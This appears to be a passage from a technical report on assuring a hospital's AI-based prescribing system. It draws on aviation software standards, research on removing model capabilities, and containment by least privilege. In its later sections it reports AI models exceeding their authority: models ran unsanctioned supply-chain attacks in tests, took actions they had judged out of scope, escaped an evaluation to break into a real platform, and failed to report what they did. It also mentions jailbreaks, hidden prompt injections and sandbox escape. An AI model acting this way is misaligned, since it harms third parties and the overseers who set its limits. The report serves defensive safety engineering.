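A supplier's name doesn't reliably show a model's lineage. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. The builder should test each candidate on the extractor's real errors and choose the one that misses the fewest.

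A second supplier has a more certain benefit if a service fails completely, because the ward can keep some roles running. With only one supplier, an outage stops extraction, checking, summaries and patients' answers at the same time.

### Waymo's driver, simulator and critic

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses one foundation model in three roles. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator creates traffic situations for training and testing the Driver, and the Critic looks for poor driving in recorded journeys. Waymo adapts the foundation model into a large "teacher" for each role, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do.

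Waymo gives several reasons for this design. The teachers are too large to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles, and students trained this way keep much of the teachers' ability. The foundation model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and road layouts that software can use to check planned paths, run simulations efficiently and score the results. Waymo also uses the roles to improve one another. When the Critic flags a poor manoeuvre, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, then tests the retrained Driver with the Simulator and Critic before release.

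It is an open question how often all three make the same mistake. Suppose the foundation model underestimates how far a load sticks out behind a lorry. The Driver might pass too close, the Simulator might draw the load too short, and the Critic might flag no problem. Waymo's account doesn't give a figure for how often such errors occur together.

Waymo does describe a separate validation layer in the car that checks the Driver's planned paths. But the foundation model also generates signals for validating paths, and Waymo doesn't explain how much the layer depends on them. If the validation layer relies on the same estimate of the load's length, it could approve the same dangerous path.

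Crash records provide evidence that doesn't depend on the Critic noticing a mistake. Waymo reports that, over more than 100 million miles, its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That is a strong result if the comparison is fair, but crash records reveal a shared error only after it has caused harm.

Comparing simulation with reality could expose some shared errors earlier. Waymo's competitor Waabi tests how closely its system's driving in simulation matches its driving on real roads, and reports a realism score of 99.7%, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Waymo says its internal benchmarks show that its own simulator is the most realistic yet.

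Waymo does not rely on a single model for everything. Waymo (2026) explains that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness, so a faster component that combines sensor data handles immediate reactions. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate.

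### Conventional checkers and safety nets

Ordinary code is the most clearly independent checker because it does not have the mistakes that come from the model's training. The ward already uses code to check dose limits and coded allergies. It could add a *parser*, a program that reads standard notation such as "500 mg tds 7/7" by fixed rules, and flag any order where the parser and the extractor disagree.

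The parser's value depends on how many of the model's errors are in notes it can read. Suppose it can read 80% of all notes but only 40% of those the extractor gets wrong, because the model fails mostly on unusual wording. If the parser catches every error in the notes it can read, the other 60% of errors go on to the checker. The checker misses 30% of those, so 18% of the original errors get through, or one every five or six days.

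Code that can prevent a failure on its own also allows a better division of assurance levels. Under the first option in the table above, engineers could develop that code to level A and the model to level C. The dose-limit software could serve as that code for extreme overdoses, but not for errors within the limit.

Engineers can sometimes correct every known error in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for two simplified aircraft collision-avoidance systems. A very large table specifies the right advice for each combination of inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and direction. The researchers train a small neural network to reproduce the table, compare the two on every entry, and store the entries the network gets wrong in a much smaller table called a *safety net*. In use, software checks the safety net first and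 runs the network only if it finds no entry.

The network alone was right on at least 97% of entries, and the combined system was right on all of them. The combined system took up almost three orders of magnitude less space than the full table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than one order less for vertical ones. The guarantee applies to the points in the table and does not automatically extend to the values between them.

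The method needs a complete list of inputs with their correct outputs, which nobody can write for doctors' notes. The builder could still test every abbreviation on the hospital's list and have code handle the ones the model misreads. That would fix "qds" in standard notation, but not a phrase such as "same as last time but half".

### Switching to a function the ward can trust

Another design runs the model until a monitor detects a problem, then switches to a simpler function. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration of this approach, called *run-time assurance*. A neural network used camera images to guide a taxiing aircraft along the centreline. Separate monitors estimated the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. Software selected the monitor with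 the most confident estimate and could slow or stop the aircraft. The engineers deliberately trained one network only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

Cofer asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. They can for an aircraft on a taxiway, because satellite navigation measures its position without using the network's camera. The ward has a simple backup, a form in which the doctor enters the drug, dose and frequency. But the ward has no comparable monitor, because only the doctor knows what the note was supposed to mean.

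The builder could send an order to the form whenever the parser can't read the note or disagrees with the extractor. That would be safe but would defeat much of the purpose of using a model. The model could complete only orders that the parser also understood, and doctors would enter the difficult 20%, about 200 a day, by hand.

One compromise is to use a second supplier's model as the monitor for those 200 notes, and switch to the form only when the two models disagree. If the second model still misses 30% of the extractor's errors, the ward will again have one wrong order every five or six days. To meet the hospital's target, the doctors who approve the orders would have to catch 17 of every 18 wrong orders that remain. The parser also needs its own list of abbreviations, because one wrong entry in a list shared with the extractor's prompt could make both the parser and the extractor misread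 the same order.

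## The avionics rule against code that no requirement explains

When the extractor and the checker misread the same abbreviation, they fail at a task the builder assigned them. The model can also do something nobody assigned it, such as recommending a dose. Avionics engineers face the equivalent problem in ordinary software, where a strict rule requires them to either account for or remove any code that no requirement explains.

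The rule comes from DO-178C, the airborne software standard. Aircraft makers must satisfy certification regulations, and authorities such as the FAA and EASA accept compliance with DO-178C as one way to do so. A company may propose another method but must convince the authority that it is adequate. According to Pothon, authorities had used DO-178C's predecessor on the same basis since 1992.

### Extraneous, dead and deactivated code

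DO-178C has three terms for code that a product does not need:

| Term | Meaning | What engineers do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Extraneous code | Code or data that traces to no requirement and is there by mistake, whether or not it can run | Remove it |
| Dead code | Extraneous code in the finished program that cannot run in any configuration | Remove it |
| Deactivated code | Code that traces to a requirement but that designers intend to run only in some configurations, or in none | Keep it, if they can prevent accidental activation |

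For example, an instruction that comes after the point where a program returns its answer is dead code. Engineers may leave extraneous code in the source files if they show that the finished program does not contain it and have procedures to keep it out of later releases.

Deactivated code takes more work to justify. Pothon explains that engineers must identify it during planning, design a mechanism that stops it from running by accident, and develop it like the rest of the program. If the code will never run in any configuration, they may develop it to a lower assurance level or verify it less thoroughly.

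The rule exists because safety analysts don't assess functions that nobody specified. They never ask what happens when such a function fails, so nobody sets an assurance level or writes tests for it. As a similar precaution, DO-178C requires engineers to explain why each derived requirement exists and send it to the safety analysts.

### An unexpected branch in the dose-limit software

DO-178C doesn't apply to hospitals, but the ward's dose-limit software is small enough to show how the method works. Suppose its requirements are to reject an order if the patient's weight is missing or more than seven days old, and otherwise to accept the order only if the dose is within the limit. The program has four steps:

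1. If the weight is missing or more than seven days old, reject the order.
2. If the order has a "trial" marker, accept it.
3. If the dose is within the limit for this drug and weight, accept the order.
4. Otherwise, reject it.

An engineer writes four tests from the program's requirements, using a drug with a limit of 5 mg per kilogram. The program should reject an order with no patient weight and an order with a weight recorded ten days ago. It should accept 400 mg for an 80 kg patient and reject 400 mg for a 50 kg patient. The program passes all four tests.

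The engineer then measures *structural coverage*, which shows how much of the program the tests have run. The report shows that the program never accepted an order at step 2. There are four possible explanations, each with a different remedy:

- **A requirement is missing.** The hospital runs drug trials that need higher doses. The engineer writes a requirement for them and sends it to the safety analysts, who might object that any doctor can set the marker. If they accept the requirement, the engineer adds a test for it.
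- **A test is missing.** The requirement already exists, and the engineer overlooked it when writing the tests. A fifth test solves the problem.
- **The code is a mistake.** Somebody added the step for a demonstration and forgot to remove it. It is extraneous code, so the engineer deletes it and runs the tests again.
- **The code is deactivated.** The requirement exists, but only for a research hospital that uses the same program, where a setting turns the step on. The engineer shows that nobody on the ward can turn it on by accident.

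A test counts towards coverage only if it is based on a requirement, even if it tests abnormal inputs. If a test written just to run step 2 counted, the engineer could raise coverage to 100% without anyone asking why the step was there.

DO-178C requires structural coverage at levels A to C, with stricter criteria at higher levels. Step 1 illustrates the differences:

| Level | Coverage that DO-178C requires | Tests needed for step 1 |
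|---|---|---|
| A | Each condition independently changes the outcome | A missing weight, an old weight, and a recent weight |
| B | Each decision goes both ways | One order that the step rejects and one that it lets through |
| C | Every statement runs | One order that the step rejects |
| D | None | None for coverage |

At level A, engineers must also verify any code the compiler adds that does not trace directly to the source. At level D, the company does not have to submit source code as evidence. Pothon explains that this makes it easier to use off-the-shelf components, whose makers often do not share their source code. Unexplained code could therefore go unnoticed at level D, but a failure at that level should have only minor effects.

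Coverage also misses unexplained code that runs every time. Suppose the program sends a copy of every order to an old server that everyone has forgotten. All four tests would run that code, so the coverage report would show nothing unusual. Engineers would find it only by checking which requirement each part of the code serves.

### Why neither check works on a neural network

Suppose the builder replaces steps 2 to 4 with a formula that a computer learned from past orders:

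score = limit − dose + 1,000 × marker

The limit and the dose are in milligrams. The marker is 1 for a trial order and 0 for any other, and the program accepts the order if the score is zero or more. Training could produce such a formula if the past orders included high doses that the hospital had approved for trials.

The four tests still pass, because none of their orders has the marker. But every order that gets past step 1 now runs the whole formula, including the multiplication by 1,000, so coverage is complete. If a 50 kg patient's order for 400 mg has the marker, the score is 250 − 400 + 1,000 = 850, and the program accepts an overdose. The exemption for trials is still there, but as a number in the formula instead of a separate step.

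An engineer could notice the 1,000 in this formula and ask about it. But in a large network, a single behaviour may depend on many such numbers, and engineers cannot map them to requirements, as *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) explains. So tracing doesn't reveal unexplained behaviour either.

Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test can reach complete coverage in larger networks too. Some language models use only part of their weights for each fragment of text, so a test can leave other weights unused. The method still doesn't work for these models, because a group of unused weights need not correspond to any one skill. An engineer could not tell which requirement was missing or what would be lost by removing the weights. The abstract of a talk, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, lists showing that unintended behaviour is absent among the main challenges in assuring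 safety-critical machine learning.

### Wrong answers and unallocated capabilities

A model can behave in unintended ways within its function or outside it. If the ward's extractor reads 10 mg as 15 mg, it performs its function badly, and the builder already has an error limit and a set of tests for such mistakes. Any learned component can make them, including a small single-purpose network.

An unallocated capability has no error limit or tests, because no requirement mentions it. Suppose a doctor writes "start warfarin tonight" and forgets the dose. The extractor should answer "unable to extract" and give a reason, but it also suggests a dose by answering "unable to extract: no dose given, 5 mg would be usual". The doctor enters 5 mg, which is too much for this frail patient. The extractor could not account for the patient's frailty, because it has no access to the patient's record.

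The extractor's tests would count that reply as correct, since the note contained no complete order and the extractor said so. But the model also recommended a dose, and recommending doses is not on the builder's list of functions. A small network trained only to fill in the five fields of an order could not have done this. A general-purpose model can both make extraction errors and give unrequested advice, and the builder can reduce the errors without affecting the tendency to give advice.

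None of DO-178C's three terms fits this capability. It is not dead code, because the model can use it at any time, or deactivated code, because it traces to no requirement and nothing stops it from running. Extraneous code is the closest match, but the supplier may have deliberately trained the model to give medical information, and other customers may want it. Engineers also can't simply apply the usual remedy of deletion, because the weights responsible for dose advice may also help the model read orders.

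A good service record would not be enough either. DO-178C allows companies to use a product's history as evidence, but Pothon notes that they have to consider whether any code was inactive during that time. Similarly, a year of correct orders provides little evidence about a skill that the model did not use that year.

### Allowing unneeded parts that do no harm

The *Overarching Properties* offer a more flexible alternative. The FAA began the work with a workshop in December 2015, and a group of specialists from industry and government developed it. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains the result, which consists of three properties that should together be enough to justify approving a product for use on an aircraft:

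- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do correctly and completely captures what the stakeholders need, including what safety analysis and regulations demand.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the description says under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not require has "no unacceptable impact", meaning that it does not compromise the safety assessment.

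Innocuity requires engineers to show that unexplained code is harmless instead of removing it. Suppose the dose-limit software contains a forgotten step that counts the day's orders. Under DO-178C, the step is extraneous and engineers should remove it, but under the Overarching Properties they could keep it if they showed that it could neither change nor delay a decision. The forgotten exemption for trials would fail under either approach because it can allow an overdose.

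Holloway explains that innocuity was included partly because a company may want to use an existing component when it needs only part of what the component does. The ward is in a similar situation. A separate condition requires the safety assessment to cover the whole implementation, because examining the unneeded part in isolation could miss interactions with the rest of the product. If engineers cannot analyse a part directly, as may happen with a bought component, they have to identify limits on it.

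The Overarching Properties are intended as another route to approval alongside existing ones such as DO-178C, but they are not official guidance. Nobody has proved that the three properties are sufficient. Holloway reports that sceptics were challenged to describe a product that had all three but should still be refused approval, and that none had done so by 2019.

The specialists also tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has the properties, but case studies in 2018 revealed deficiencies in that approach. The applicant now has to argue, with evidence, that the product has them. In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway say this changes what applicants negotiate with authorities. Applicants using a conventional standard agree with authorities on how to meet known objectives, while those using the Overarching Properties also have to propose and justify the objectives.

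### A battery monitor that fell short on two properties

Daw and Holloway list case studies that include a drone's geofencing system, a code generator and several uses of machine learning. The most relevant is a level D battery monitor for a backup supply that keeps an aircraft's data recorder running for several minutes after the main power fails. The monitor's makers could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because their data did not represent operating conditions well enough, but they did establish innocuity.

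*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) describes the first phase of the project. The monitor has two neural networks, one estimating how far the battery has aged and the other how much charge remains in the current cycle. Better estimates would allow longer gaps between maintenance by avoiding unnecessary charging and discharging. The data came from laboratory tests of four lithium-ion batteries. The researchers used three to develop the first network and only one to train the second, which helps explain why the data fell short.

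To show innocuity directly, the researchers would have had to identify the parts of each network that no requirement called for. They considered this too difficult and constructed an indirect argument:

1. The safety assessment identifies every way the component could fail that might have an unacceptable impact.
2. The component's requirements mitigate each of those failures.
3. The component meets its requirements.
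4. Therefore, no part of it can have an unacceptable impact, whether or not anyone can identify that part.

Paul and colleagues call this an "ad-hoc solution". Step 3 also makes innocuity depend on correctness, which is hard to reconcile with the later result that innocuity held when correctness could not be fully shown. Daw and Holloway do not explain the difference in their summary. The case is encouraging, but an assessor should not treat it as proof that a harmless component can be approved without evidence that it works. Holloway says that approval normally needs all three properties.

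### Three cameras and a runway

A later study by much of the same team dropped the requirement that the component mitigate every failure itself. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline after touchdown. Neural networks estimate the aircraft's position and heading from three cameras' images, and the flight management system steers.

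A network may give a wrong answer for a normal image that resembles nothing in its training data. It has no other information to check the answer against, so no requirement on the network alone can prevent the harm. Under the revised argument, the system that receives the answer can handle the error. In this example, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

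This is a more realistic way to protect against a learned component, but the flight management system would give no warning if a common failure made all three estimates wrong in the same way.

The argument also depends on a complete list of failures. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove mathematically for non-deterministic systems operating in the real world, and that several difficult questions remain before anyone can rigorously validate the approach. In *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (2025), Späth and colleagues applied the properties to three other machine-learning systems, for landing guidance, collision avoidance and engine monitoring. The strategies had some common ground but differed with the technology and its use, so an assessor can't expect a standard argument.

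### Whether the ward's model could qualify

All the machine-learning systems in these studies were built for a known function. Nobody can list everything the ward's model can do, so the builder cannot examine each unneeded capability. The indirect argument avoids that problem because it requires a list of harmful effects instead, but the builder may not be able to make that list complete.

The answer depends largely on what the model can send to the rest of the system. Each network in the battery monitor produces one percentage, which can be too high, too low, missing or late. Whatever else the network has learned can cause harm only in one of those ways. The ward's roles range from nearly as limited to completely open:

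| Output | Harmful effects | Can the builder list them all? |
|---|---|---|
| The extractor's five order fields | A wrong, missing or late value in any field | Yes |
| The extractor's reason for not extracting | Any misleading statement to a doctor | Only if software allows a fixed set of reasons, such as "dose missing" |
| The checker's decision to pass or warn | A missed error, a false warning or a late answer | Yes |
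| The summary | Any false, missing or misleading statement in a page of text | Only in broad categories |
| A reply to a patient | Almost anything that text can persuade a patient to do | No |

If the extractor had to choose from a fixed set of reasons, it could no longer recommend a dose to the doctor. Its knowledge of doses could still influence the order, perhaps by leading it to replace an unusual dose with a common one. But that would put a wrong value in one of the five fields, which the builder's requirements already define as an error. Restricting the output thus turns an unallocated capability into a source of errors that the builder knows how to measure.

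Measurement can still miss unwanted behavior. Suppose the model tends to halve doses when a note mentions hospice care. Every halved order would have the right format and pass the dose limit, and the builder would discover the error only if the test notes mentioned hospice care. The trial marker posed the same problem, but an engineer could read its formula. The argument for the extractor therefore has to rely on both tests and safeguards that examine every order in service, including the checker and the doctor's approval. It also needs stronger evidence than the battery monitor's did, because the extractor's worst credible failure is a fatal dose.

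For replies to patients, a category such as "harmful advice" would make the list look complete, but the builder could not determine from it what to test for or what software should block. If a nurse read every reply before it went out, the builder would have to show that nurses notice harmful advice on subjects nobody anticipated. An assessor could reasonably accept an innocuity argument for the extractor's five fields and reject one for the patient answerer, even though both use the same model.

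## Removing, disabling or containing capabilities no role needs

No role on the ward requires breaking into computers, but some general-purpose models can do it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network with strong defences and told models to take control of part of it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended, so the result doesn't show that they could break into a real hospital. But a builder who moves to a newer version of a model can acquire a serious capability that the requirements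 don't include.

The builder has four options for such a capability, listed here from the strongest claim to the weakest:

| Option | What somebody must show | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the capability | The model can't do it, and neither further training nor added text easily restores it | Supplier |
| Disable it | The model could do it, but no input it receives in service will trigger it | Supplier, with some help from the builder |
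| Deny it the means to act | Whatever the model writes, the software around it won't carry out the harmful action | Builder |
| Accept its effects | Anything the capability can still cause is tolerable under the safety assessment | Builder, with the assessor's agreement |

The claim that a skill has been removed from a model is stronger than the claim that the model cannot act on it, and is usually harder to support. Suppliers can rarely prove removal, but a builder can often show that ordinary software will block an action. Denying the model the means to act may therefore give an assessor better evidence than removal would, even though the model keeps the skill.

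### Removing the capability

Since engineers can't simply delete a skill from a model's weights, researchers have tried to keep models from learning it, train it out afterwards, or build a smaller model without it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent models from learning about dangerous biology by filtering text about it out of the training data. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Software first searched every document for terms on a list and kept the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two. In one version, the researchers discarded all the rest. In another, they used a small classifier to review the flagged documents for the final stage of training and kept almost half of them, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

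O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant text. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. This is good evidence that the knowledge was removed, but not that the removal is permanent, since 300 million tokens is only about one two-thousandth of the text used to train the models. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated skills.

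The filtered models could also use dangerous knowledge that appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool, so a model in a role with web access could regain what the supplier had removed. A technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text gave some further protection, but no defence in the study withstood retraining combined with dangerous information in the prompt.

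Discarding whole documents also wastes the useful text in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. This reduced the models' medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, with less damage to the skills the researchers wanted to keep. With token filtering, their largest models needed 7,000 times as much computation to learn the same amount of medicine.

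Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further. During *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, they periodically adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with a billion weights then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression reduced performance on the text the model was meant to keep, but this trade-off improved in larger models.

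Durability may depend on the type of model. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of openly available protein models was effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". For the ward, this matters mainly if the hospital runs a downloaded model or fine-tunes one. If the supplier hosts the model and nobody retrains it, the skill is more likely to return through a prompt that supplies the missing knowledge.

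A supplier with a finished model can try *unlearning*, which is further training meant to erase a skill. Unlearning often seems more effective than it is, because the model may stop showing a skill that remains in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues note that at most a few hundred steps of retraining consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) adds a second stage after unlearning, in which a new model with random weights is trained to imitate the old one's outputs. The new model can copy only what appears in those outputs, so a hidden skill is less likely to survive. This makes unlearning harder to reverse, but it takes a lot of compute because the new model goes through as many training updates as the original did in pretraining. The experiments used Korean and English text, and arithmetic mixed with English. These skills are probably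 easier to separate from each other than reading a prescription is from recommending one.

Building a narrow model raises a similar difficulty. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) found, on an artificial task, that a network sometimes has to train on a wide range of data to learn one narrow skill. This happens when skills build on each other, so that training on the simpler ones speeds up learning the harder one. The paper also tried to extract skills from large models by *pruning*, or deleting parts of the network. It found that a skill often isn't confined to one set of parts, so deleting an unwanted skill may damage a wanted one. It then investigated further training that makes the model unlearn the unwanted skills and gathers the wanted ones into parts that engineers can keep.

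A supplier could instead plan for removal before training begins. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model with separate groups of weights for four additional capabilities. Engineers can switch off any group and leave the rest of the model in place, whereas with data filtering the researchers had to train a different model for each combination of capabilities they compared. Of these methods, switching off a group of weights is the closest to deleting a module from a program, provided that the capability stays in its own group.

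All these methods work best when someone can identify the unwanted skill and separate it from the wanted ones. A supplier could plausibly remove knowledge of dangerous biology from a model for hospitals, but it could hardly remove the ability to recommend doses, because the order checker uses much of the same knowledge to recognise a dangerous order.

### Disabling it with refusals and classifiers

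Suppliers usually leave the skill in the model and try to stop people from using it. In *refusal training*, they show the model requests it should decline, paired with suitable refusals, and adjust the weights until it declines similar requests. They may add *classifiers*, separate models that check requests or replies and block those that appear harmful.

A capability blocked by a refusal or a classifier resembles deactivated code, which stays in a program but must not run by accident. Engineers can prove that code is inactive by examining the setting that controls it and every path that leads to it. They can't prove this for a refusal, because it depends on the model recognising a request that can be worded in countless ways. A classifier at least adds a separate barrier, but it was also trained on examples and can miss a new wording. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method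 of generating *jailbreaks*, inputs that get past such safeguards, which worked against even the best-defended systems.

OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and searches for new ones with automated attacks. It can also make the model refuse more requests from users it considers high-risk. These measures reduce the risk, but they can't rule out other jailbreaks. A builder also can't assume that the next version will refuse as reliably. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, as thezvi quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI adjusted two models' refusal boundaries after their resistance to jailbreaks declined.

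### When a model exceeds its authorised scope

A model can also use an unneeded skill without anyone asking it to. Suppliers try to prevent this by training models to stay within the task the user has authorised. In 2026 AISI tested how well this training worked in GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks and gave the model security-testing tasks inside a simulation, so no real system was at risk.

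The pre-release model completed a *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. These attacks were outside the test's scope, and according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI then changed the instructions to limit the test to a list of local systems. The model still occasionally completed such an attack. It often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

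Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that the model sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, for example because it considered the action harmless. AISI says the main limitation is the model's awareness of the simulation, because signs that the environment was artificial may have changed its behaviour.

OpenAI's own test produced the opposite ranking. It recreated an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a security evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* reports the results, which OpenAI also obtained without the usual safeguards:

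| Model | Completed an unsanctioned attack in AISI's simulations | Exceeded its authority in OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% (fewer tests) | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 0% |

A builder would have expected the newer model to be safer after seeing only OpenAI's result, but less safe after seeing only AISI's. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, but acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested limits what such results reveal. None of these tests resembles a hospital ward, so none provides a rate that the builder of the ward's system could use.

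On 28 September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Press accounts give no failure rates, so readers cannot compare these results with AISI's.

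Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that was better at finishing complex tasks but sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to get a model to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. The ward's builder needs that balance less, because none of the ward's roles benefits from a model that works around obstacles.

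### Denying the means to act

Under the principle of *least privilege*, engineers give each part of a system only the access its function requires. The order extractor reads one note and returns a few values, so it needs no tools, no stored files and no network access of its own. The builder can enforce this outside the model:

1. Turn off any tools that the supplier's service offers, such as web search or a place to run code.
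2. Run the program that calls the model under its own account, and let that account connect only to the supplier's service and the order screen.
3. Accept a reply only if it contains the five order fields or one reason from a fixed list.
4. Check that the drug, route and frequency are on approved lists, and that the dose and duration are numbers with permitted units.
5. Discard any other reply and show the doctor a blank order form.

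If the model replied with a plan for attacking the pharmacy's computers, the program would discard the plan. Unlike a refusal, this protection doesn't depend on how clever the model is or what wording prompted the reply. The contracts over tool calls described earlier are useful for roles that need tools, but there is far less to check when a role has no tools.

Instructions are a poor substitute for removing or containing a capability, as an AISI evaluation of several models shows. AISI authorised agents to attack a simulated network and named some systems as out of scope. According to OpenAI, the agents also had live internet access to download tools, and AISI had disabled the cyber classifiers. The investigation found 19 events in which agents went beyond the exercise, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. Some of the actions affected real people and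 organisations. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

AISI responded by restricting internet access and monitoring actions as they happen. It is also reviewing its evaluations so that containment no longer depends on the model's behavior, SecurityBrief UK reports. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

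Containment can fail too. An agent at OpenAI had got through a gap in the company's network restrictions before that pause, and the configuration mistake in AISI's simulated network let models reach protected services directly. AISI also warns that *sandboxes*, restricted environments in which an agent can run programs, may become less reliable as models get better at escaping them. The builder should therefore prefer a role with no tools to one with powerful tools inside a sandbox. For roles that need tools, engineers have to test the restrictions.

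### Accepting the effects, and the FDA's policy on functions it does not review

Some capabilities will remain after all these measures. The builder can then argue that their remaining effects are acceptable, as the innocuity property allows in aviation. The US FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020), a nonbinding guidance document, describes a related method for medical products that combine a function under review with others that the agency doesn't review.

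The FDA uses "function" to mean a distinct purpose of the product, so a program that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions. If only the analysis function requires review before sale, the manufacturer checks whether storage or transfer affects the safety or effectiveness of that function. If either does, the manufacturer checks whether the effect could increase risk or reduce performance, and includes any such effect in the hazard analysis. An approved product may therefore contain functions that the FDA never assessed, and the agency intends to make this clear in its public summary.

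The guidance suggests questions for finding these effects. Suppose the FDA reviewed the ward's order checker but not its patient answerer:

| Question | Answer on the ward |
|---|---|
| Does the other function supply data to the one under review? | Yes, if staff file patients' conversations in the record that the checker reads |
| Do they share code that the reviewed function needs? | Yes, they share the software that assembles requests, and the model itself |
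| Can the other function write to storage that the reviewed function uses? | No, because the answerer's account can't change records or orders |
| Can it slow the reviewed function down? | Only if the reserved share of calls fails to protect the checker |

Because the model is shared, a builder that adopts a new version to give patients better answers also changes the checker. Under the guidance, manufacturers should assess whether a change to an unreviewed function could significantly affect the reviewed one. The guidance also recommends separating functions as far as possible, so that the reviewed function is easier to assess on its own.

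An unallocated capability doesn't quite fit the policy, because it isn't a purpose of the product. The closest match is a general-purpose computing platform such as a smartphone. The FDA doesn't regulate the platform but may assess how it affects a medical app running on it. For security risks, the FDA tells manufacturers to assume that somebody may harm the function under review through the other functions, deliberately or by accident. The ward's builder should make the same assumption about the model's unneeded capabilities, instead of estimating how likely the model is to use them.

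However, the FDA's question is narrower than whether a capability is harmless. If the patient answerer persuades somebody to stop taking a vital medicine, the order checker still works correctly, so an assessor who looked only for effects on the checker would miss the harm.

### Dealing with one unneeded skill on the ward

The builder can apply all four options to the model's ability to break into computers. That ability is a realistic danger even if nobody on the ward asks for an attack, because a letter in a patient's record could contain hidden instructions to start one.

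**Removal.** The supplier probably won't remove the model's skill at attacking computers, because other customers use it to find weaknesses in their own software. The builder can't remove it from a hosted model either. It could replace the extractor with a small specialised model that never learned the skill, but the summariser and the answerer need a general-purpose model's command of language. The builder therefore can't claim that the skill is absent from the ward.

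To disable a capability, the builder keeps the supplier's refusals and classifiers switched on and tests them. Engineers could hide attack instructions in 200 test records. If the model follows none of them, the builder can be 95% confident that it would follow fewer than 1.5% of similar instructions. But an attacker would choose different instructions, and the result would apply only to that version of the model. The builder should therefore treat the refusals and classifiers as a useful extra barrier and give them no credit in the safety calculation.

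None of the four roles can run programs or open network connections, and neither can the summariser's copies. Their output could still lead to either indirectly. A summary could include a link that a doctor clicks, so the software displays summaries as plain text. A reply could contain database commands in place of a drug name, so the software accepts only names on the hospital's list.

Engineers can test all this without the model by replacing it with a small program that returns the most hostile replies they can devise, including links, commands, requests for missing tools and very long text. If the surrounding software handles every kind of reply safely, the result also applies to the next model version. This is the strongest evidence the builder can get for this skill, although it depends on the engineers thinking of every route.

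The model can still write misleading text that people read. A summary might include the message "Your session has expired; telephone this number and give your password." The hospital can train staff never to act on such a request, and software can flag telephone numbers that don't appear in the record. The safety analysts must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The extractor leaves them very little risk to assess, because it can return only checked values or a reason from a fixed list.

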